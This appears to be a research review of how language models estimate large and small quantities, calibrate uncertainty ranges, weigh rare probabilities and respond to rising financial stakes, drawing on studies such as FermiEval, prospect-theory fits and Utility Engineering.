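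The token probabilities did much better here than for marbles and parking tickets. GPT-4o mini had some information about its uncertainty that its stated ranges left out. Even so, a range meant to miss 1% of the time missed 10% of the time.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that models base their estimates on only part of the range of plausible answers. If a model uses only 65% of the range, asking for 99% certainty instead of 90% won't help much. This explanation fits the flat results, but it is an assumption, and the researchers did not observe it inside the models.

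They also corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. For each calibration question, they measured how far the true answer y lay outside the model's range from L to U:

miss = max(L − y, y − U).

If the model gives a range of 10⁹ to 10¹¹ and the answer is 10¹³, the range misses by two powers of ten. With 500 calibration questions and a target of 99% coverage, the 496th smallest miss determines how many powers of ten to add to both ends of every new range.

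The corrected ranges contained the answer about as often as they should. At the 99% level, the correction also more than halved a score that penalizes both misses and unnecessary width. But it adds the same width to every range, however familiar the question. If the 496th miss were four orders of magnitude (an invented figure), a range of 10⁹ to 10¹¹ would become 10⁵ to 10¹⁵. Such a range reflects the uncertainty but is little help in deciding whether to pay $500 for a check. The guarantee also holds only if new questions resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for an unfamiliar risk.

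In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, as in epidemics and financial markets. More capable models extended the growth too aggressively, so the upper end of their forecasts was too high, while the lower end stayed in place. Scores based on one threshold, such as whether a number will exceed 10,000, did not reflect this error and ranked the more capable models as better. An agent relying on such forecasts might overestimate a possible loss.

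### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Averaging 30 estimates is more reliable than using a single one if their errors point in different directions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this approach in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

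The individual answers were poor. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% were within a factor of about three of the truth, and 30% to 63% were wrong by more than a factor of a hundred. The prompts asked for explicit reasoning, but the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes.

Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the switch at around two million (10^6.3). For each power of ten further from that point, the typical error grew by between 0.21 and 0.48 of a power of ten. At a rate of 0.3, a model would underestimate two billion by a factor of about eight and overestimate one millionth by a factor of about 5,000. This pattern of over- and underestimation explains only a small part of the errors. The study didn't include probability estimates, so we can't assume that models exaggerate tiny risks to the same extent.

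Fortuna and Bertalanič divide the exponent error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u.

Here μ is the model's average error across all questions, c is the extra error it repeats on a particular question, and u is the variation from one answer to the next. Averaging repeated answers reduces only u. Suppose the true answer is 10^13 and a model's answers are 10^10.8, 10^11 and 10^11.2. Averaging the exponents gives 10^11, which is a hundred times too small. Because the answers are close together, this wrong figure also looks reliable.

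The part specific to each question, c, accounted for about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors. At that level, 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Teams of 30 reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the errors had been in random directions, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

The models first answered alone, then saw each other's answers and revised their own in two further rounds. Discussion reduced the spread of answers within teams by 93% but left the shared error practically unchanged. A company that treated agreement among its agents as a sign of accuracy would become more confident for no good reason.

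Combining different models helped a little more. Groups of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups of copies of one model. But no combination was more accurate than the best single model, because different models tended to make errors in the same direction on the same questions. The models may have learned from similar texts, or the questions may be misleading. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of this overlap, since an audit found possible mistakes in only 5.5% of the questions.

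These results come from fairly small models. Stronger models with reasoning switched on would probably give better individual answers, but their errors could still be similar. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected estimates from 241 models. The average was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, while human experts disagree widely. Nobody can check this estimate yet, but models often share errors on questions that do have answers, so the agreement of 241 models shouldn't count as 241 separate opinions.

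### Multiplying one uncertain number by another

An agent may have to estimate both the probability of a fault and its cost. Suppose it puts the probability at one in a million, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and the loss at $2 billion, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. These figures are only for illustration. The central estimates give the same expected loss as before, $2,000. If the two exponent errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of their sum is

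√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12.

The 95% range for the expected loss therefore extends 2.2 powers of ten in each direction, from about $13 to $310,000. If the errors always pointed in the same direction, the standard deviations would add up to 1.5, and the range would run from about $2 to $1.7 million.

An agent should use the average of the probabilities in this range, not the figure in the middle. In a simpler case, the chance of a fault is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in ten million. The midpoint in powers of ten is one in a million, which gives an expected loss of $2,000. But the average of the two probabilities is about one in 200,000, which gives $10,100. The average is higher because the larger probability is much further above the midpoint than the smaller one is below it.

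The same thing happens with the continuous ranges, where the average expected loss is about $55,000. An agent that underestimated its uncertainty would get a much lower figure, even if both of its central estimates were right. In FermiEval, models' 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only 65% of the time. If errors are normally distributed on a log scale, the models assumed a standard deviation about 36% as large as the real one. The table shows how underestimating the standard deviation this much would affect the software example.

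| How uncertain the agent believes it is | 95% range for the expected loss | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $2,000 only | $2,000 |
| As overconfident as the models in FermiEval | $320 to $12,500 | $3,100 |
| Correctly | $13 to $310,000 | $55,000 |

All three agents would pay $500 for the check. Only the last would pay $10,000, although the check would be worth more than five times that.

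## Do models weigh small probabilities and large amounts in proportion?

An agent may know that a software fault has a one-in-a-million chance and would cost $2 billion, yet give either figure too much or too little weight when it chooses. In an expected-value calculation, a loss that is twice as large or twice as likely counts twice as much. People often choose differently. The same person may buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy, though each pays out less on average than it costs. Researchers have mostly used a theory of human choice to test whether models have similar habits.

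### Two curves from prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, keeps the basic shape of expected value but bends both of its inputs. A value function replaces each gain x with

v(x) = x^ρ.

Value grows in proportion to the amount if ρ is 1, but if ρ is below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. The standard estimate of ρ for people is 0.88, which makes $2 billion count about 440 times as much as $2 million, instead of 1,000 times. Losses follow a similar curve multiplied by λ, which is about 2.25 for people, so losing $100 counts for more than winning $100 (loss aversion).

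A weighting function replaces each probability p with

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, w(p) equals p. If γ is below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. A gamble with a single prize is worth w(p) × v(x).

For very small probabilities, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so w(p) is about p^γ, and the chance counts for (1/p)^(1−γ) times what it should. With the human estimate for gains, γ = 0.61, a one-in-a-million chance is given 1,000,000^0.39, or about 220, times its actual probability. The table shows how quickly the effect of a modest difference in γ grows.

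| Probability | Weight ÷ probability, γ = 0.61 | Weight ÷ probability, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 1 in a million | 220 | 2.0 |
| 1 in a billion | 3,200 | 2.8 |

When a gamble offers a small chance of a large prize, the value curve lowers its worth to the chooser and the weighting curve raises it. A ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $2 billion has an expected value of $2,000. Its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is exactly as good, is x × w(p)^(1/ρ). This is about $300 with the human value curve and no probability weighting, and about $437,000 with the human weighting curve and value proportional to the amount. With both human curves, it is about $139,000, or 70 times the expected value. A chooser with the same weighting curve but a value curve that levels off faster could still arrive at $2,000, so a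 single choice can't show whether the chooser weighs either the probability or the amount in proportion.

### Curves fitted to models' choices

Researchers separate the two curves by changing the figures step by step and noting when a chooser switches from one option to the other. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used 35 pairs of lotteries from an earlier study of people in Vietnam. In one series, the safer option has a 30% chance of paying $40 and otherwise pays $10. The riskier option has a 10% chance of paying a prize that rises from $68 to $1,700 over the series, and otherwise pays $5. The safer option has an expected value of $19, so a chooser who goes by expected value switches when the prize reaches $150. A chooser who switches later may be giving too little weight to large prizes or to the 10% chance. Another series, with different probabilities,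 helps distinguish these two explanations, and a third adds losses.

In an earlier study, *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked nine models to accept or reject each of a series of sure amounts in place of a gamble. A model that accepts a sure $40 but rejects a sure $50 has contradicted itself, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo avoided this often enough to be worth analyzing. Neither model distorted the probabilities of gains. GPT-4 Turbo overweighted small probabilities of loss even more than people do, though its choices about losses were erratic and sometimes went against its stated strategy.

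The prompt stated the expected value of every gamble, which makes the result for gains less impressive. A model could get a perfectly straight weighting curve by comparing that figure with the sure amounts. The example gamble that Ross and colleagues print has a 10% probability. Their game follows a 1992 experiment on people, which used no probability below 1%, so we can't tell from the fits how either model would have treated a one-in-a-million chance.

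Wang and colleagues ran each of their 35 choices 256 times on seven newer models. Prospect theory fit the choices of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B poorly, but its fit for the other five models met the researchers' standard. The table gives γ for four of those five and for people. The last column extends each curve to a probability of one in a million, far below any in the experiment.

| Chooser | γ | Weight given to 10% | Extended to one in a million |
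|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.685 | 17% | 78 times too much |
| Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 19% | 345 times too much |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.867 | 13% | 6 times too much |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 14% | 13 times too much |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.888 | 0.14% | 210 billion times too little |

The last column is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the lotteries tested. Their smallest probability was 10%, which is 100,000 times larger than one in a million, and their largest prize was $1,700. Several other formulas have roughly the right shape but can give very different results for tiny probabilities. One that economists use, exp(−(−ln p)^0.62), also gives 10% a weight of about 19%, but it multiplies one in a million by about 6,100 instead of 220. Estimates for people don't extrapolate consistently either. Under the human curves that Wang and colleagues use as their benchmark, the $2 billion ticket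 is worth about $1,500, roughly 1% of the $139,000 above.

The fits also describe choices made under tight restrictions. Wang and colleagues told the open-weight models to answer without reasoning. They let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but prohibited them from calculating expected values. These restrictions make sense if the aim is to imitate quick human judgment, but they rule out the calculation a capable model would normally do. GPT-5 Mini's odd curve may therefore be a poor guide to its choices when it is free to calculate.

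Wang and colleagues mainly found that the curves shift when words replace numbers. They first measured what each phrase meant to each model by having it choose between a numerical chance of winning $100 and a chance of the same prize described in words, such as "unlikely". Then they put the phrases into the original lotteries. Appetite for risk changed little in most models, but probability weighting and loss aversion changed a lot. Qwen2.5-32B's γ fell from 0.87 to 0.61 when phrases described the riskier option.

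However, some of the phrases were poor substitutes for the numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model had treated that phrase as about 46%. Qwen2.5-14B is a fairer test because its phrases matched the numbers closely. Its γ still rose from 0.90 to 1.74 when both options used words, a change from slight overweighting of small probabilities to strong underweighting. But prospect theory already described this model poorly, as it did one other. The instability is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

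The phrases are even less informative about very small risks, because the lowest stated probability in the $100 comparison was 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure for "highly unlikely" was 2.5%, the midpoint between zero and 5%, so the model could have taken the phrase to mean any probability below 5%.

### Near-optimal choices with distorted probabilities

A model can distort probabilities without choosing badly. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people a game with ten boxes, some red and some blue. One box hides a coin, and the player bets some of their points on that box's color. The split between colors ranges from 6:4 to 9:1, so the smallest probability is again 10%.

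All five models picked the more common color almost every time, which people often failed to do when the split was 6:4. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, nearly as well as the best possible strategy. They bet around 90% of their points whatever the split, while people bet cautiously at 6:4 and more at 9:1. Gemini 1.5 Pro bet so little that it scored worse than people.

The fitted curves showed more distortion in the models than in people. The models chose as if likely events were even more likely than stated and unlikely ones even less likely, which is the opposite of the usual human pattern. This did almost no harm here, because someone who thinks a 60% chance is 80% will still bet on the more likely color.

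The distortion may reflect good play rather than misjudgment. Always picking the likelier color is the best strategy, but a choice model that assumes some inconsistency will tend to represent such steady choices as an exaggerated probability. The same distortion would be much more harmful in a decision that depends on a rare event, such as whether to run the $500 check. The game doesn't test such decisions, because a player can do well by ignoring the less likely color.

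### Rating a loss and choosing to avoid it

Whether models treat a loss that is ten times larger as ten times as bad depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The models also chose between coin-flip gambles and sure amounts. The ratings are evidence of how models translate money into words about feelings, not of whether they feel anything.

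When nine chat models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, the ratings rose much more slowly than the amount. The exponents, which play the same role as ρ, ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. A £12 gain is 60 times as large as a £0.20 gain, but its rating is only about 4.5 times as high at an exponent of 0.37 and 4% higher at 0.01. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £2 or less at 76% of the maximum on average, which left little room to rate larger gains higher. Most of the models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion.

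Most of the newer models chose very differently. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.5 and two GPT-5 models each accepted at least 94% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure amount, and at most 10% of those with a lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 84% and 11%, respectively. The exceptions were mostly older models. GPT-4o mini accepted 54% of the gambles with the lower expected value, and Llama 4 Maverick refused most gambles of either kind.

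The models' ratings differ from their choices mainly because they rate each amount alone, while a choice puts at least two outcomes side by side. Marks and Vollberg therefore warn against concluding that the models have one set of values for feelings and another for decisions. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the amounts in a single prompt, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is almost proportional. Seeing their own earlier ratings had a smaller effect, with exponents of about 0.34 to 0.56. These comparisons covered only two models, but the same thing happened when the amounts were percentage changes in a stock price.

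The same models' ratings could be very compressed or almost proportional, depending on the prompt. This fits the earlier point that a compressed internal number line doesn't determine how a model weighs amounts.

The gap matters when a company uses ratings to make decisions. Suppose an agent scores the severity of each risk in a separate request, and a program multiplies the score by the probability. One risk is a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 billion, an expected loss of $2,000. Another is a one-in-50,000 chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of $40. If the severity score grew with the size of the loss raised to the power 0.37, the larger loss would score only 13 times as high as the smaller one. Because the smaller loss is 20 times as likely, the program would rank it first. The exponent comes from amounts of £12 or less, so it may not apply to losses this large. Asking the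 agent to state the loss in dollars would avoid this error.

Every gamble in the study had a 50% chance of each outcome. The choices therefore show that several newer models compare small amounts accurately, but they don't test small probabilities at all. (Lotteries with prizes in the millions are a separate matter.)

### Does a larger problem get a larger answer?

Scope insensitivity is psychologists' term for people valuing a good nearly the same however much of it there is. In the best-known example, people said how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

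An early, informal test found something similar in GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The tester described a problem that kept some share of a company's staff from working one day a week, and asked what percentage of revenue the company should spend to solve it. Once the problem affected more than 25% of staff, the model's answer stopped changing. It also hardly changed when the affected employees couldn't work at all. But when the tester asked about every share in the same chat, starting with the smallest, the insensitivity disappeared. Marks and Vollberg later measured the same effect of comparison with ratings.

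The test is now mainly of historical interest. It used one old model, and most versions asked for a "gut" reaction. Even a sensible manager might give similar answers for different shares, because the cost of fixing a problem doesn't always grow with the number of people it affects.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applied stricter tests from economics. It had models vote on tax-funded public programs and inferred from the votes how much each program was worth to the person the model was advising. One test compared a local watershed with the whole region around it, which should be worth at least as much because it includes the watershed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less than the watershed in five of eight comparisons. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that counted.

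Some models barely responded to the cost either. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the household earned $75,000. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time when the tax was $3,000. At that level, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes, and GPT-5.6 Terra did 8% of the time.

Passing a scope test shows only that a model values a larger amount more, so a model can pass without valuing amounts in proportion. A model that would pay $100 for the watershed and $101 for a region 50 times its size would pass. To show proportion, researchers would have to vary the amount over several powers of ten and compare the prices. They would also need to repeat the question in different words, because *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that paraphrasing alone produced a wide spread in the prices inferred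 from models' choices.

### Utility curves from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to map what models value on a much larger scale. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and required them to answer "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, and in most experiments each prompt ran ten times. The researchers then gave every outcome x an average utility μ and a spread σ that best explained the choices:

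P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should pick each half the time. The larger the gap relative to the spread, the more consistently it should pick the better one.

They used the same method for different numbers of lives or amounts of wellbeing. The utilities often lay close to a logarithmic curve,

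U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the quantity and a and b are constants for each group or good. On this curve, going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 million to 10 million. That sounds like severe scope insensitivity. The close fit is partly a matter of selection, though, because Mazeika and colleagues left out cases in which the curve fitted badly.

The shape could also come from errors in reading numbers, because the method measures utility by how consistently a model chooses, not by how much it would give up. A model might value every life equally but misread numbers by about 20% in either direction, whatever their size. It would then confuse 1 million with 1.2 million as often as 100 with 120. If the errors were normally distributed on a log scale, a logarithmic curve in the formula above would fit its choices perfectly, and the model would look insensitive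 to scope even though it wasn't.

Gambles could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a model must choose between saving 2,000 people for certain and a coin flip that saves either 100 or 10,000. The coin flip saves 5,050 on average, so a model that values outcomes in proportion to the number of lives saved would choose it. On the logarithmic curve, the coin flip is as good as saving √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000 people for certain, so the model would choose the certain 2,000. A model might also make that choice out of caution, but choosing the coin flip would be strong evidence against the logarithmic curve.

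Mazeika and colleagues found that in more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility requires. This is some evidence that the utilities reflect more than consistent preferences. But their example is a coin flip for $100, which leaves open how the models would treat gambles over thousands of lives.

The curves also produced the paper's most widely discussed result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such an exchange rate comes from setting two utilities equal:

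a₁ ln(N₁) + b₁ = a₂ ln(N₂) + b₂.

The exchange rate between the two groups is the same for any number of lives only if the slopes a₁ and a₂ are equal. If b₁ and b₂ are equal but a₂ is 10% smaller than a₁, one life in the first group is worth one in the second, but a million lives in the first are worth 4.6 million in the second. A small error in fitting a slope could look like a large bias when the numbers are big enough.

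### Can forced choices reveal stable values?

A model with no preference between two outcomes still has to write "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues found that such models often pick the same letter even when the options are swapped. They treat this as a sign of indifference and average the two orders, which gives a 50:50 split. Averaging also much improved how well the utilities predicted choices the researchers had set aside, which supports their interpretation.

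But averaging corrects for indifference only when a model shows it by favoring one answer letter. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the circumstances. With those options, between 48% and 100% of each model's stated preferences were neutral. "It depends" is often a reasonable answer to a question about lives, but a forced choice can't distinguish it from valuing both outcomes equally.

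The wording of the options may matter even more. The prompt asked which of two "observations about the state of the world" a model would prefer, such as 600 people from one group or 500 from another being saved from terminal illness. A critic who reran the experiment argued that models may treat these as two pieces of news, not as a decision about who lives. When the critic rewrote each option to say that one group is saved and the other dies, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions.

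One of the researchers replied that different wording describes a different state of the world, so the utilities needn't match. That is a fair defense of the method, but it weakens the claim about trading lives. If the exchange rate shrinks when the prompt makes the trade explicit, we can't infer from the original figure what the model would do in a real trade. Mazeika and colleagues showed that their rankings barely changed with the language, punctuation or labels of the options. The order of the preferences therefore seems much more stable than their size, and expected-value calculations depend on size.

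The same critic found that the fitted utility of $600,000 was sometimes higher than that of $800,000. The models almost certainly don't prefer less money, and in the critic's experience they answered correctly when asked about such pairs directly. The error probably arises because the method infers the order of most pairs from other choices instead of comparing them directly. Requiring utility to rise with the amount of money would prevent the error, but it would also hide any real reversals.

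Even accurate utilities may not predict what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on subjects such as countries, animals and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Yet the paper reports that the outcomes the models preferred failed to work as incentives for their behavior. A company that wants to know whether its agent will pay $500 to prevent a $2 billion loss would learn more by giving it that decision, with varied amounts and probabilities, than by asking which of two losses it would rather not hear about.

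## How do choices change as the stakes rise to millions and billions?

Marks and Vollberg found that several newer models choose gambles almost entirely by expected value when no more than £12 is at stake. We can't tell from this how they would choose with millions at stake, where people tend to become more cautious. If a model turns down a favorable gamble over a large sum, it may have misjudged the numbers, or it may be treating the money as a careful person would.

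### Even-odds gambles from $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organization Rethink Priorities tested models on gambles that differed only in size. Each gamble was equally likely to pay half its expected value or 1.5 times its expected value. The smallest paid $5 or $15, and the largest paid $5 million or $15 million. For every gamble, the models accepted or rejected 41 sure amounts spaced evenly between the two payoffs, answering each question 50 times. The amount at which a model switched from rejecting to accepting gave its certainty equivalent.

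| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million | Certainty equivalent at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | $9.6 to $10.4 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about −8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about −5% | about −15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about −10% | about −24% | $7.6 million |

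The two smaller open-weight models stayed close to expected value throughout. The four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose, and Claude Sonnet 5 would have given up an average of $2.4 million to avoid the largest gamble.

A misread power of ten is an unlikely cause. The prompt stated the expected value of each gamble, so the models didn't have to calculate it. A model that dropped three zeros from only the payoffs would have accepted every sure amount, because even the lowest was half the expected value. Sonnet's 24% discount equals an exponent error of only −0.12.

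Some of this caution is what we would expect from a sensible person. Economists often describe the declining worth of extra money with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is equally valuable. For someone with wealth W, an even-odds gamble between L and H then has a certainty equivalent of

CE = √((W + L) × (W + H)) − W.

For someone with logarithmic utility and $100,000 of wealth, the discount is about 0.001% for the smallest gamble and about 13% for the largest. Gemini and Opus were about as cautious with $10 million as this person would be. Their 5% discount at $10 is harder to justify, since a swing of $5 hardly matters to someone with $100,000. Sonnet's 24% is more than logarithmic utility can produce at any level of wealth, though the somewhat more risk-averse utility function −1/x gives about 25%.

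Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the frontier models respond to the stakes. They suggest the models may be imitating people, who became more cautious in experiments as real payoffs grew. Larger and more advanced models have sometimes given more human-like answers to questions about preferences, which would fit this explanation. Claude 3 Opus, for example, matched the typical human answers on four of six such questions.

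They also suggest that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, teaches caution that grows with the consequences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model to several target levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Training can therefore set a model's attitude to risk, which makes the explanation plausible, but this doesn't show that ordinary post-training had this effect on the frontier models.

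The results for the two smaller models may depend on the prompt. In a separate set of gambles with expected values from $4 to $200, Llama 4 Maverick became more cautious as the stakes rose. It valued a coin flip for $8 or nothing at about $3.40 (85% of its expected value) and one for $400 or nothing at about $123 (62%). Qwen3 8B took the sure amount over gambles of this kind, however small that amount was. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose by expected value throughout. The smaller models may have looked risk-neutral in the main experiment partly because the prompt gave them the expected value, but the two experiments also used different spreads between the payoffs.

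GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly risk-neutral in a gamble for 20 tokens, a made-up currency, however the researchers worded the question. But it was willing to give up $800,000 to avoid a $10 million gamble, so a test with small stakes can mislead about how a model chooses when the stakes are large.

All these gambles had even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues did not test very unlikely but extreme outcomes, which they acknowledge may matter most to safety researchers.

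### A 1% chance of $10 million

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, included less likely and much larger prizes. They asked 54 models for advice on choosing between a lottery and a guaranteed payment. One set of lotteries offered a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10. The other set offered:

- a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of $1,000;
- a 1% chance of $10 million;
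- a 1% chance of $1 billion.

They varied the guaranteed payment to find each model's certainty equivalent. They asked each question ten times, or 30 times for the two largest prizes, and reversed the order of the options in half the runs.

Only 29 models passed the researchers' checks. A model had to correctly answer at least 95% of a set of questions about risky decisions, including some that required calculating expected utility, and give reasonably consistent answers in the main tests. These checks make it less likely that the remaining models were cautious because they couldn't do the math. They also removed the models most likely to make numerical errors, so the results provide little evidence about how common such errors are.

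The models often treated the $10 lotteries as math problems. Fourteen of the 29 models had an average score of −0.017, the same score a model would get by always following expected value. That score is slightly below zero because the guaranteed payments were whole dollars. For a 50% chance of $10, a model that accepts a sure $5 but rejects $4 has an estimated certainty equivalent of $4.50. This is $0.50 below the expected value, or 5% of the prize, and averaging −0.05 with zero for each of the other two lotteries gives −0.017.

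On the larger lotteries, the same 14 models had average risk premiums ranging from −5% for Grok 4.3 to −44% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fish and colleagues needed prizes of at least $1,000 to distinguish the models. The table shows some of the scores, which use different scales for the two sets of lotteries.

| Model | $10 lotteries (difference from expected value, as a share of the prize) | Larger lotteries (risk premium) |
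|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | −1.7% | −5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −4.3% | −6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.4% | −13% |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.3% | −13% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.7% | −27% |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.7% | −35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.7% | −39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −4.3% | −43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.0% | −51% |

GPT-5.4 was much more cautious than its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini. The Rethink Priorities experiment found a similar difference between frontier and smaller models. But size doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4 Pro, averaged −30%.

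The averages may hide a sharp change between the $1,000 lotteries and the largest ones. The lowest guaranteed payments for the two largest prizes were $10,000 and $1 million, each a tenth of the expected value. A model that followed expected value for the $1,000 prizes but always took the guaranteed money in the two largest lotteries would average between −36% and −41%. Eleven of the 29 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in this range. A model that discounted all five lotteries by 39% would also score in this range, so we would need separate results for each lottery to know which pattern is more common.

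GPT-5.6 Sol's 39% discount here could be consistent with its 8% discount in the even-odds gamble. The even-odds gamble paid at least $5 million, whereas a 1% lottery almost always pays nothing. Someone with logarithmic utility and about $6 million of wealth would discount the $10 million even-odds gamble by 8%. The same person would discount the larger lotteries by about 28% on average, which is closer to Sol's 39%.

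The models gave different reasons for accepting or refusing a gamble. Grok 4.20 favored a 1% chance of $10 million over a sure $30,000 for someone who wanted to maximize expected value, wasn't extremely risk-averse, and didn't need ready cash. Claude Opus 5 took the $30,000, arguing that nobody could repeat the gamble often enough to receive its average payoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro also took the $30,000, citing a 99% chance of regretting the gamble. None of these replies suggests that the model misread the prize.

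### When $30,000 is the better choice

A 1% chance of $10 million has an expected value of $100,000, more than three times the guaranteed $30,000. With logarithmic utility, its certainty equivalent depends on the chooser's wealth. For a probability p of winning X and otherwise nothing, the formula is

CE = W^(1 − p) × (W + X)^p − W.

For someone with $100,000, this gives

100,000^0.99 × 10,100,000^0.01 − 100,000 ≈ $4,700.

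Taking $30,000 is therefore reasonable for this person, even if they understand every number. The next table applies the same formula to other levels of wealth.

| Wealth | Worth of a 1% chance of $10 million | Worth of a 1% chance of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $4,700 | $9,600 |
| $1 million | $24,300 | $71,500 |
| $10 million | $69,600 | $472,000 |
| $1 billion | $99,500 | $7.0 million |
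| Expected value | $100,000 | $10 million |

On this curve, the gamble is better than $30,000 only for someone with more than about $1.4 million. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have less, so the cautious answer is a good default if the model knows nothing about their finances. Grok's advice was too narrow because logarithmic utility isn't extreme risk aversion. A company worth $1 billion should take the gamble.

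Claude's argument is less convincing for such a company. The company can't repeat the gamble either, but giving up a sure $30,000 would hardly affect it. If a model gives the same answer regardless of the client's wealth, it is probably following a general rule against long shots instead of considering how much the money would matter. Researchers could test this by adding the client's wealth to the prompt and checking whether the certainty equivalent rises.

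For someone with $100,000, making the prize a hundred times larger only about doubles the value of the lottery. A model that responded this weakly might look as though it couldn't distinguish $10 million from $1 billion. (The $1 billion lottery still has a finite expected value, unlike the St. Petersburg game, which raises further problems.)

### How to separate caution from a numerical error

A model that read $10 million as $10,000 would calculate an expected value of $100 and also take the $30,000. To identify the error, researchers would have to offer smaller guaranteed payments and find where the model switches to the gamble. The table shows where it would switch under four explanations.

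| How the model values the lottery | Switching point for a 1% chance of $10 million | Switching point for a 1% chance of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| By expected value | $100,000 | $10 million |
| With logarithmic utility and $100,000 of wealth | $4,700 | $9,600 |
| By expected value, but with the prize misread as a thousand times smaller | $100 | $10,000 |
| By treating a 1% chance as zero | $0 | $0 |

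Caution and misreading lead to almost the same switching point for the $1 billion prize, but to clearly different ones for the $10 million prize. When the prize grows a hundredfold, a consistent misreading makes the lottery's value grow a hundredfold too, while logarithmic utility only about doubles it. Fish and colleagues' smallest payments for these lotteries were $10,000 and $1 million, too high to distinguish between the last three rows.

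If a model's choice changes when "$2 billion" becomes "$2,000,000,000" or "one in a million" becomes "0.0001%", its attitude to risk can't fully explain the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues tried 37 rewordings of a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens, including versions with decimals and with "5 in 10 times". Across the most stable 80% of the rewordings, the certainty equivalent varied by at most 0.004 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but by 0.86 tokens for Claude Opus 5. Many of the rewordings changed only the tone or layout, so Claude's variation doesn't necessarily reflect trouble with numbers. The test would be more informative with long numerals and tiny probabilities, where earlier experiments suggest that notation matters more.

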